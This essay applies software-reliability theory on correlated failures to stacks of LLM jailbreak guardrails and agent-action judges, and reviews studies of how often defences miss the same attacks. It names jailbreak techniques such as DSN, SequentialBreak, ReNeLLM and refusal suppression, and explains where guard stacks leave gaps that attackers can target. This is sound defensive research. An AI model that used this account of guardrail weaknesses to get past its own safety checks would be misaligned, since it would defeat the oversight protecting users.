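Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when developers of aircraft and railway systems sometimes had separate teams write the same program so that the versions could check one another. The argument for doing this assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

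Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before entering the experiment.

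Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

Some of these failures occurred because more than one programmer overlooked the same fact. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers allowed for only one of the two. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Running the worse program alongside the better one would therefore have given no extra protection against this mistake.

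Combining the programs usually helped, even though they were clearly not independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when the experimenters grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the trios were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson themselves stressed that the experiment did not show that extra versions are useless.

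Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. If the difficulty of an input is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it, then for two programs developed in the same way:

joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

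The variance can't be negative, so two such programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Suppose that, for half of all harmful requests, each of two guardrails misses 2% of attacks, and for the other half each misses 38%. Within each half, their misses are independent. Each guardrail misses 20% overall, so multiplying gives 4%. The true joint miss rate is:

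½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² = 7.24%

This can happen even if the guardrails share no training data or design. When one misses an attack, there is a 95% chance that the request came from the hard half, which raises the other's chance of missing it from 20% to 36%. The correlation between their misses is about 0.2, all of it due to request difficulty.

The gap is much wider when difficult inputs are rare. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times as often, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures.

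The target model can create the same kind of overlap when researchers measure attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the target alone refuses half of all attacks, and two guardrails each miss 20%, independently of each other and of the target. The ASR is 10% with either guardrail and 2% with both. Multiplying the two single-guardrail rates gives 1%, which is too low because it counts the target's refusals twice.

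### When layers find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that the same inputs are hard for both programs. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller drop that assumption. They consider programs built by deliberately different methods, so that an input may be hard for one and easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance:

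joint failure rate = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance can be negative if the requests that are hard for one guardrail are easy for the other. In the guardrail example, suppose each still misses 20% of attacks overall, but every attack has a 2% chance of getting past one guardrail and a 38% chance of getting past the other. Together they miss 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, of attacks, well below the 4% expected from independence. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* for redundant hardware, where components face operating conditions that vary in difficulty.

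The WildGuard results on Vicuna-13B are slight evidence of this pattern, because the input filter did far better against LLM-Fuzzer and the output classifier did better against DrAttack. But two attacks are too few to establish a negative correlation, and two guardrails can complement each other across attack families while still doing poorly on the same requests within each family. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions and cannot infer it from how differently the versions were made.

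The models of software failure assume that inputs arrive with fixed frequencies, but a jailbreaker chooses the inputs, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out. In the example where both guardrails struggle with the same half of requests, an attacker who learns which half that is can send only those requests, which doubles the joint miss rate to 14.4%. The correlation between the guardrails' misses also falls to zero, because the misses are independent within the hard half, so a low correlation doesn't by itself mean that a stack is safe.

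### Can a diversity score pick the layers?

Ideally, we could measure how different candidate guardrails are and combine the most diverse ones. Machine-learning researchers hoped to do the same with classifiers in general. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compared ten measures of diversity, including the correlation between errors, the share of cases that both members of a pair get wrong, and how much difficulty varies between cases.

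In simulations where the classifiers were equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent, all ten measures closely tracked how much a majority vote improved on the best single classifier. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested the measures on real classifiers by building 14,700 teams of three to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours and combining their outputs in several ways. There, no measure had a correlation above 0.47 with a team's improvement over its best member, and most correlations were far lower. They concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value in that experiment.

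This is a reason to be cautious about diversity scores, but it doesn't apply directly to a stack in which any layer can block. In most of the methods studied, such as voting and averaging, the other members can outweigh the accurate ones. When either layer of a two-layer stack can block, the stack's miss rate is the share of attacks that both layers miss, so there is no need to predict it from a diversity score.

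With three or more layers, scores for pairs are not enough. Take four equally common attacks and three guardrails that each miss two of them:

| | Guardrail A misses | Guardrail B misses | Guardrail C misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Attack 1 (25%) |
| Stack 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None (0%) |

In both stacks, every pair of guardrails misses exactly one attack in common. That is 25% of the attacks, the rate expected from two independent layers that each miss 50%, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Three independent layers would together let through 12.5% of attacks, but one stack lets through 25% and the other lets through none. Telling the two stacks apart requires testing all three guardrails on the same attacks.

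### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher attacks two defences separately, finds that the same harmful requests succeed against both, and reports that the defences fail on the same inputs. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker may have used a different prompt for each defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* admits that an earlier version of the work made this mistake, and separates three quantities:

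| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Co-vulnerability | Adapt prompts to each defence separately, then compare which requests succeed | Can an attacker get the same requests past each defence? |
| Co-failure | Send identical prompts to both defences | Do both miss the same prompt? |
| Residual attack success | Attack the complete stack | How often does an attacker beat the system actually in use? |

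The formula with ρ gives the joint miss rate only when both layers receive the same prompts, so ρ must be the correlation from a co-failure test. Using the correlation from a co-vulnerability test can give a very different joint miss rate.

An attacker could write each of ten harmful requests in two forms, as fluent role-play and as encoded text, and try them against a perplexity filter and a guardrail that judges the meaning of a prompt. If all the role-play gets past the filter and all the encoded text gets past the guardrail, co-vulnerability is complete, because every request gets past each defence in some form. But if the filter blocks all the encoded text and the guardrail blocks all the role-play, co-failure is zero, because none of the twenty prompts gets past both.

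The two results don't determine how well the stack will work. Perhaps no prompt can be both fluent enough to pass the filter and disguised enough to pass the guardrail, in which case the stack stops everything. Or the attacker may find that splitting each request into innocent-looking sentences gets all ten past both defences. The separate attacks never produced such prompts because getting past either defence alone didn't require them.

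Co-failure can also be high when measured co-vulnerability is low, because a limited search for working prompts depends partly on luck. Suppose the search against one defence succeeds only on requests 1 to 5, and the search against the other succeeds only on requests 6 to 10. The defences appear to have different weaknesses, but all ten successful prompts might get past both if the researcher tried each prompt on both defences.

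Interactions between the layers can also change the result. Suppose a filter that recognises known jailbreak wording would block a certain prompt, but a defence that randomly alters characters would not. Used separately, the two defences do not both fail on this prompt. But if the character changes come first, the filter may no longer recognise the wording and may let the attack through. Running the filter first would avoid this failure, so the same two defences can let different attacks through depending on their order.

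*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports attacks on six defences around Vicuna-7B, both one at a time and as a complete stack. In 47.3% of cases, the request succeeded against all six defences separately. The attacker succeeded against the stack in 57.3% of cases, so the estimate from separate attacks understated the stack's attack success rate by ten percentage points.

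## How often defences fail together

Stacking defences multiplies protection only if they miss different attacks. Two 2026 studies measured how often defences miss the same ones. The first, on jailbreaks, found no pair of defences that clearly shared more weaknesses than two repeats of the same attack would produce. The second, on AI agents' actions, found that two language-model judges often miss the same cases, while a judge and a set of fixed rules seldom do.

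### Seven defences and two attacks

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) first published the jailbreak study as *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, then reran it with better controls as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and two older open models: Vicuna-7B, which refuses few requests, and Llama-2-7B, which refuses many more.

Five of the seven defences can block a prompt: a windowed perplexity filter, a simpler filter for odd-looking tokens, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, and two linear probes, one on an early layer of the target model and one on a middle layer. The other two change what the target does. One adds a prompt that encourages refusal, and the other works like SmoothLLM, taking a vote among the target's answers to several altered copies of the prompt.

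The main attack was a genetic search that assembled fluent prompts and adjusted them to each defence. In the second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. The team ran each attack three times with different random seeds, so every attack success rate (ASR) below is based on 300 attempts. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered because a defence blocked them or the target refused.

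| Defence around Vicuna-7B | ASR, genetic search | ASR, language-model attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote among altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
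| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The vote helped a little, and the other five defences made no detectable difference.

The guard model was barely better than no defence against the second attack, while the refusal-encouraging prompt, which was useless against the first, cut the ASR to 7%. A larger search can't explain the guard model's decline, because the second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, while the genetic search tried 720. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that the guard detects the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the second attack uses a language model to rewrite the request itself until it looks harmless. Of the 300 attempts, 55 got past the guard only with the second attack and six only with the first.

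A developer who tested only the genetic search would therefore pick the guard model as the one layer to keep, even though its result depended more on the choice of attack than almost any other defence's. Estimates of shared failure have the same problem, since two defences may seem to fail together under one attack but not under another.

### A probe that recognised harm and blocked no attack

The middle-layer probe separated the benchmark's harmful requests from its harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, and it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests when they were plainly worded. After the genetic search disguised them, it blocked none in 300 attempts. The disguise lowered the probe's score by an average of 66 points, and the highest-scoring disguised prompt reached only −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

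Lowering the threshold would block more harmless requests. Alotaibi and colleagues set it to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests, which cover similar subjects to the harmful ones. The early-layer probe was worse, with an AUC of 0.64 for detecting harm and 0.87 for telling apart two collections of harmless prompts, so it mostly detected topics.

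The middle-layer probe's apparent recovery on Llama-2 came mostly from blocking attempts that would have failed anyway. It blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but the attack had succeeded against the undefended model on only one of those 48 requests.

### Two attacks on no defence at all

To see which defences share weaknesses, the team compared the requests that succeeded against each one. The search produced different prompts for each defence, so this tests whether defences fail on the same requests, not on the same prompts. Among the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The first version of the study reported 0.30 to 0.75 for fifteen pairs and concluded that the layers do not fail independently.

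Those figures are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they seem, because the correlation would be above zero even without a defence. Requests differ in difficulty, so two attacks on an undefended model tend to succeed on the same ones. Alotaibi and colleagues compared their three runs against Vicuna with no defence and found an average correlation of 0.620 between the lists of successful requests. At an ASR of 74%, two runs with that correlation agree on about 85 requests out of 100, compared with about 62 by chance.

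Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.620, the highest by 0.026. The three estimates used for the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so that excess is well within the noise. The defences tend to fail on the same requests, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular pair of mechanisms is responsible.

The first version also used the same random numbers for searches against different defences, which could create correlation. If neither defence affected the search, both searches followed the same path and produced the same prompts. The rerun gave every search its own random seed.

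The second attack led to the same conclusion, with a lower baseline of 0.296 that one pair exceeded by 0.030. On Llama-2, the three baseline estimates were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which are too far apart to use for comparison. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests to Llama-2, so a few lucky successes could change the correlation a lot.

Pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values are weak evidence that the guard complements the other layers, because it missed only 3% of attacks, and two layers with very unequal miss rates can't have a high correlation. The guard and the perplexity filter, which missed 72%, had a correlation of about 0.11, the highest possible for those miss rates. Nearly every request that got past the guard must therefore also have got past the filter, so the filter added almost nothing to the guard in this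 test.

### How much of the overlap is request difficulty?

Alotaibi and colleagues measured each request's difficulty by its success rate against the bare model. They then calculated how strongly two defences' failures were correlated when difficulty was held constant. For the fifteen pairs without the guard, this reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. They also fitted a statistical model in which difficulty is the only thing that defences share. It predicted a correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed 0.585.

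The 71% is specific to this attack and target. Accounting for difficulty removed 48% of the association under the second attack and 34% on Llama-2. The figure on Vicuna is probably high partly because the defences were weak. If a defence changes nothing, an attack on it is a repeat attack on the bare model, so the bare model's results will predict the outcome.

Errors by the automated judge that scored the answers could also have distorted the correlations. The judge changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded 4.7% of the time when given the same prompt twice. One of the researchers relabelled 618 of the answers by hand, mostly the doubtful ones, and found more successful attacks than the judge had. When these labels replaced the judge's, the baseline fell to 0.594 and none of the fifteen pairs exceeded it. The conclusion therefore still holds, though relabelling by a single annotator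 is a weak check.

### The same prompts for every defence

The team also tested how often the defences fail together. For one of the three runs, they collected the final prompts from all eight searches, seven against the defences and one against Vicuna alone. They then sent all 800 prompts to every defence and to Vicuna alone.

| Defence | Prompts blocked, of 800 | ASR | Correlation with no defence |
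|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Odd-token filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal-encouraging prompt | – | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Vote among altered copies | – | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything, so Vicuna's own answer came back every time. A shared blind spot would be a surprising explanation, since the filter checks for improbable text and the probe examines the target's internal state.

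The last column explains almost all the pairwise results. When at most one defence in a pair substantially changes the answer, the lower of the two defences' correlations with the undefended model predicts the pair's own correlation to within 0.04. Without the undefended model as a control, a researcher could mistake inactive defences for ones with closely related weaknesses.

The number of prompts a defence blocks doesn't show how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its results correlated at 0.97 with those of the bare model, because Llama-2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. The odd-token filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.52, so it was stopping attacks that would otherwise have worked.

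### The assembled stack

The genetic search succeeded 2.3% of the time with all seven defences in place and 3.0% of the time with the guard model alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six layers added anything.

Without the guard, the attack success rate against the six remaining defences combined was 57.3%. Against the best of them alone, the vote among altered copies, it was 64.7%, so the other five layers lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. The team also attacked four two-layer stacks, and none did better than its stronger defence alone. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, while its best defence alone let through 5.3%.

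The estimate from separate attacks was too low for every stack where the comparison was informative, including by ten percentage points for the six-layer stack around Vicuna. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the layers.

Luck could produce much of the same gap. An attack on a stack has to succeed only once, but the estimate is the probability that several separate searches all succeed. A single run against the bare model succeeds on 74% of requests, but by the correlation formula, two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. Two defences that did nothing would therefore have an estimated rate of about 67% and a measured rate of about 74%. The three two-layer stacks without the vote had similar figures, with estimates of 65% to 67% and measured rates of 72% to 76%.

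The error has not always gone in the same direction. In the first version, which set the thresholds differently, the estimate from separate attacks was an ASR of 19.0% for the six layers, but the direct attack found no prompt that got past them. Both versions support testing the stack itself rather than correcting the estimate by some standard amount.

Interactions are easier to see in the false positive rate (FPR), which here counts refusals by the target model as well as blocks. When the seven defences were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83%. No defence had refused the extra 23 requests out of 100 by itself, so overlap between the layers' separate errors can't explain them. Two of the layers change Vicuna's input or how it answers, and the probes then measure the altered computation.

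Alotaibi and colleagues calculate that if the layers' errors were independent, the false positive rate would be 81%, close to the measured rate. But Vicuna refuses 8% of requests without any added defences, and the calculation counts these refusals seven times, once for each layer. Counting them once gives about 68%. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts look toxic, the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts.

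### Rules and language-model judges

Yang tested layers that each catch most dangerous cases, which makes shared errors easier to measure. The layers check what an AI agent proposes to do, such as deleting a database or sending a password to a public website. The test set has 1,119 such actions, of which 560 should be blocked and 379 allowed. The other 180 call only for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates.

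One layer is a list of 174 text patterns. The others are judges, which are language models that read the action and decide whether to stop it. The main panel has GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Every layer was tested on the same fixed actions, so the test directly measures how often layers fail together, but no attacker adjusted the actions to get past them.

The pair of judges worth about 1.32 layers in the last section were Claude Haiku and Claude Opus. Each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, and 29 of these were the same. The rules missed 75, but only seven of those were among the 59 that Opus missed. The formulas for correlation and equivalent layers then give:

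| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Correlation | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −0.02 | 2.06 |

The correlation between the two judges is (0.0518 − 0.0111) ÷ 0.0943, or about 0.43. Between the rules and Opus, it is (0.0125 − 0.0141) ÷ 0.1046, or about −0.02. The divisor in each case is the product of the two standard deviations. Although the rules are slightly less accurate than Haiku, pairing them with Opus lets through only a quarter as many dangerous actions as pairing Haiku with Opus.

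Correlation accounts for 4.1 of the 5.2 points of joint misses by Yang's judges, so adding a different kind of layer helps more than making each judge more accurate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the errors of two claim-checking models in the same way and finds that the correlated part is often the smaller one. When it is, making each model more accurate reduces joint errors more than making the models less alike.

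The other pairs follow the same pattern. If actions sent to a human reviewer count as missed, any two of the four judges provide 1.22 to 1.44 equivalent layers, while the rules paired with any one judge provide 1.86 to 2.09. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helps. A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges.

Yang requested verdicts from Opus 5, but the service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches, usually without notice. A repeat that kept the version of each of the three Claude models fixed gave considerably different individual miss rates but similar results for pairs, at 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rules with a judge.

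Yang does not conclude that the rules and the judges fail independently. None of the four pairs passed the main statistical test Yang had set for independence, largely because joint misses were too rare to estimate precisely. On another team's set of risky command-line snippets, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence in their misses.

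### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer added

Yang took each possible stack of three judges and counted how many of its misses a further layer would catch. Counting escalations to a human as misses, the four stacks missed between 19 and 32 dangerous actions. Adding the rules caught 17 to 28 of these, while adding the remaining judge caught 0 to 13.

Summed over the four stacks, rules added as the fourth layer caught 86 of the other layers' misses, while a fourth judge caught 22. Individual accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer the rules, which missed 13.9% of dangerous actions by themselves, compared with an average of 13.3% for the judges. The rules added more because they catch many of the cases that judges tend to miss, whereas most of the cases one judge catches are also caught by other judges.

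Adding patterns for cloud services reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stacks missed exactly the same actions as before. Each three-judge stack already blocked every action that the new patterns caught.

A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own but caught nine of the stacks' misses, counted in the same way. That is more than the cloud patterns caught but far fewer than the main rules did. A layer has to catch enough dangerous actions overall, as well as some that the other layers miss. In the part of the test set about cloud services and similar systems, the main rules missed 53% of dangerous actions, so they would leave about half of a judge's misses uncaught even if the two failed independently.

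### Escalations to a human

A judge in Yang's study could also answer "review" and pass the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more often than any other layer. Whether these count as caught or missed changed five conclusions:

| Result | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its correlation with the three Claude judges | 0.15–0.25 | 0.33 or higher |
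| Equivalent layers when paired with a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Misses by the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 catches | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

When escalations count as caught, GPT-5.5 appears to be by far the best judge and the least similar to the others. Both advantages shrink or vanish when escalations count as missed. Counting them as caught suits a company whose staff review each escalated action before the agent can carry it out. Without that review, an escalation gives no protection. Yang had no data on human reviewers, who would also make mistakes, so the study can't show how many of the 47 actions they would have stopped.

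The contrast between rules and judges holds under either method. Haiku and Opus together provide 1.32 equivalent layers under both, while the rules and Opus together provide 2.06 or 2.09, depending on the method.

### Shared errors among other models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar correlation between judges' errors on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, so nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

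Kohli calculates that under majority voting, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. In a guardrail stack, one correct layer is enough to block an attack, so Yang's measure is more relevant. Applied to Kohli's figures, it gives the nine judges the equivalent of about 2.6 independent layers.

Evidence about guard models is thinner. Chang and colleagues' tests of GuardrailAgent included jailbreaks that had definitely drawn a harmful answer from ChatGLM3. Llama Guard 4 missed 40.8% of these when it checked the prompts, and it caught only 13.7% of the missed ones when it checked the answers. For OpenAI's moderation tool, the figures were 56.2% and 3.1%. The output checks may miss the same kinds of jailbreak as the input checks, or they may just be weak. Nobody can calculate the correlation between the two checks' failures without the output checks' miss rates on all the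 jailbreaks.

Detectors of different kinds can also miss the same prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares Llama Guard 3 with Latent Guard, a detector that reads the target model's internal state. Both detectors missed the same 366 persuasively worded harmful requests that Llama-3-8B then answered. The count was 411 for Gemma-3-12B and 568 for Qwen3-8B. These counts show that joint misses are common, but not whether there are more of them than expected if the two detectors missed prompts independently.

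The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two separate classifiers of different sizes. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. On these attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave a lower ASR than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers. The team chose the averaging weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights worked almost as well.

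Anthropic's probe did well, whereas the probe around Vicuna added nothing under attack. Anthropic's attack set was fixed, while the search against Vicuna's probe adapted to it. This can't fully explain the difference, because 700 of the 800 shared prompts came from searches that were not aimed at Vicuna's middle-layer probe, and it still blocked only 30 of them. The design of the probe probably matters more, since Anthropic's read every layer of the target and followed the answer as the target wrote it. A probe can therefore complement a classifier, but reading the target's internal state does not guarantee that it will.

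### Difficulty or a shared blind spot?

Yang notes that the judges' correlations are about as large as the 0.30 to 0.75 in the first jailbreak study. This similarity means little, because Yang gave two layers the same action, while the jailbreak study attacked each defence with different prompts and later found a correlation of 0.62 with no defence present. The layers also differed in effectiveness. Each of Yang's layers stopped most dangerous actions, so its misses provide information about the layer itself. In the jailbreak study, most of the defences around Vicuna stopped almost nothing, so their failures mainly reflect which requests Vicuna would answer.

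Neither study can separate joint misses caused by a difficult case from those caused by a blind spot that two layers share. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers went into the score and how escalations were counted. The rest aren't necessarily due to a shared blind spot, because the score measures difficulty only roughly.

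Yang also checked whether judges share a weakness for commands that are encoded or otherwise disguised. Two judges both missed an action less often when it was disguised, the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce, though there were few such cases. In Kohli's study, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the nine judges' shortfall from independent voting. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

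The best way to fix a weak stack depends on why its guardrails fail together. If they learned the same thing from similar data, replacing one with a different kind of guardrail should help. If some requests are hard for any guardrail to recognise, the replacement will have trouble with them too. If the failures overlap because the target model answers some requests too readily, better safety training for that model may help more than another filter. Alotaibi and colleagues propose testing whether the correlation changes when the target changes but the defences stay the same.

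The near-independence of rules and judges also holds only when nobody has written the actions to defeat them. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them, which leaves only the judge to stop it.

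## Which combinations block more, and what each layer adds

An extra guardrail is worth adding only if it blocks attacks that the existing ones miss. When Luo and Han tested combinations in their CASCADE framework, a second guardrail usually did, but a third or fourth at the same point in the pipeline added much less. The most useful pairings combined guardrails with different weaknesses, often one that checked prompts and one that checked answers.

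### How CASCADE narrowed the field

Luo and Han began with 19 single-turn attacks and 15 defences, far too many to test in every combination. They cut both lists down in four steps:

1. They sorted the attacks into five types, gave every attack of a type the same number of attempts, and ran them on six undefended models. They kept five attacks as representatives.
2. They tested how much each defence, and each combination at a single stage, harmed answers to ordinary requests. From each group of combinations of the same size, they kept the four that did the least harm.
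3. They ran the five attacks against the surviving combinations on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, two weak models that leave a defence plenty to stop.
4. They joined the best combinations from different stages and tested the results in the same way.

No role-play attack made the final five, because the fixed personas did worse than plain harmful requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Attack | How it works | Attempts per request |
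|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Fixed template with an optimised suffix | 15 |
| DSN | Optimised suffixes that discourage refusal | 15 |
| Refusal suppression | Instructions that forbid the usual wording of a refusal | 5 |
| SequentialBreak | Hides the request in a series of prompts, such as a question bank or a game | 36 |
| ReNeLLM | A language model rewrites the request and sets it inside another task | 80 |

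A request counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. The main score is the percentage by which a defence cuts each attack's success rate (ASR), averaged over the five attacks and both models. For example, a drop in ASR from 80% to 20% counts as a 75% reduction.

### Diminishing returns among output guards

The table shows what happened as Luo and Han added output guards. YuFeng-XGuard is a guard model that explains its verdicts.

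| Output guards | Measured ASR reduction | Prediction from average rates | Prediction attack by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | – | – |
| WildGuard | 70.8% | – | – |
| GuardReasoner | 67.2% | – | – |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 15.8% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| The same two and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% | 87.4% |
| All four | 87.6% | 97.3% | 87.4% |

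We calculated the predictions from Luo and Han's published rates. Llama Guard leaves 33.0% of attack success and WildGuard leaves 29.2%. Multiplying the two gives 9.6% for the pair, a reduction of 90.4%. This is only approximate, because each rate is an average over attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. For the last column, we multiplied the rates separately for each attack and model, then averaged the results.

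Predictions made separately for each attack are within a percentage point of the measurements, so most of the shortfall comes from an attack that is hard for every guard. On Vicuna, SequentialBreak succeeded on 97% of requests with Llama Guard, 65% with WildGuard, 56% with both and 53% with all four guards. ReNeLLM's success rate fell from 38–39% with either guard alone to 11% with both and 3% with all four. Averaging across attacks hides this difference, as averaging hides the difference between easy and hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failure.

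The close match does not mean that the guards fail independently on each attack, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancel. With DSN on GPT-3.5, the pair let through 11% of requests, while multiplying the two guards' individual rates predicts under 4%. With ReNeLLM, the pair did better than predicted. The counting rule also makes the pair look better relative to the prediction. A request counts as broken for a single guard if any answer gets past that guard, so one answer may break it for Llama Guard and a different one for WildGuard. It counts as broken for the pair only if the same answer gets past both. When each of SequentialBreak's three variants had only one try on Vicuna, the pair let through 13.8% of requests, compared with a prediction of 10.6%.

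A guardrail that works well alone may add little to a stack. GuardReasoner alone cut attack success by 67.2%, but it stopped only 18% of the attacks that Llama Guard and WildGuard together had let through. YuFeng-XGuard had little to add because it was weak even alone.

### Weak guards that fill a gap

The perplexity filter was also weak by itself, with an average reduction of 19.2%. Nearly all of that came from one attack, DSN, which it cut from 93% to 1% on Vicuna. Prompt Guard 2 stopped the Adaptive and refusal-suppression attacks completely but left DSN at 60%. Together, the two gave a 69.6% reduction, compared with the 62.8% expected from multiplying their average rates.

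The filter added much less once WildGuard was present, because WildGuard already caught most DSN prompts. Adding the filter to Prompt Guard and WildGuard raised the reduction from 86.7% to 90.2%. Against the fluent prompts in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the filter added almost nothing to a guard model. How much a layer adds therefore depends on the attacks and on the other layers.

The clearest cases of one guardrail blocking attacks that another missed were between guardrails that act at different stages. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on Vicuna for the two attacks that were hardest to block. One of the guardrails, gpt-oss-safeguard, is an open OpenAI model that judges text against a written policy.

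| Guards | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Input: Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | 19% | 48% |
| Input: the same two and WildGuard | 6% | 16% |
| Output: Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 53% | 4% |
| Two input guards and three output guards | 19% | 1% |

Input guards did better against SequentialBreak, and output guards did better against ReNeLLM. In the combined stack, the three output guards nearly eliminated successful ReNeLLM attacks but blocked no additional SequentialBreak attacks. A developer who had tested only SequentialBreak would have seen no benefit from adding the output guards.

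### The three recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend a different combination of guardrails for each of three priorities. Utility is the average percentage change in AlpacaEval win rate across Llama-3.1-8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. Delay is the change in Llama-3.1-8B's average response time on one high-end graphics processor.

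| Priority | Stack | ASR reduction | Utility | Guard parameters | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard; self-reminder; Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
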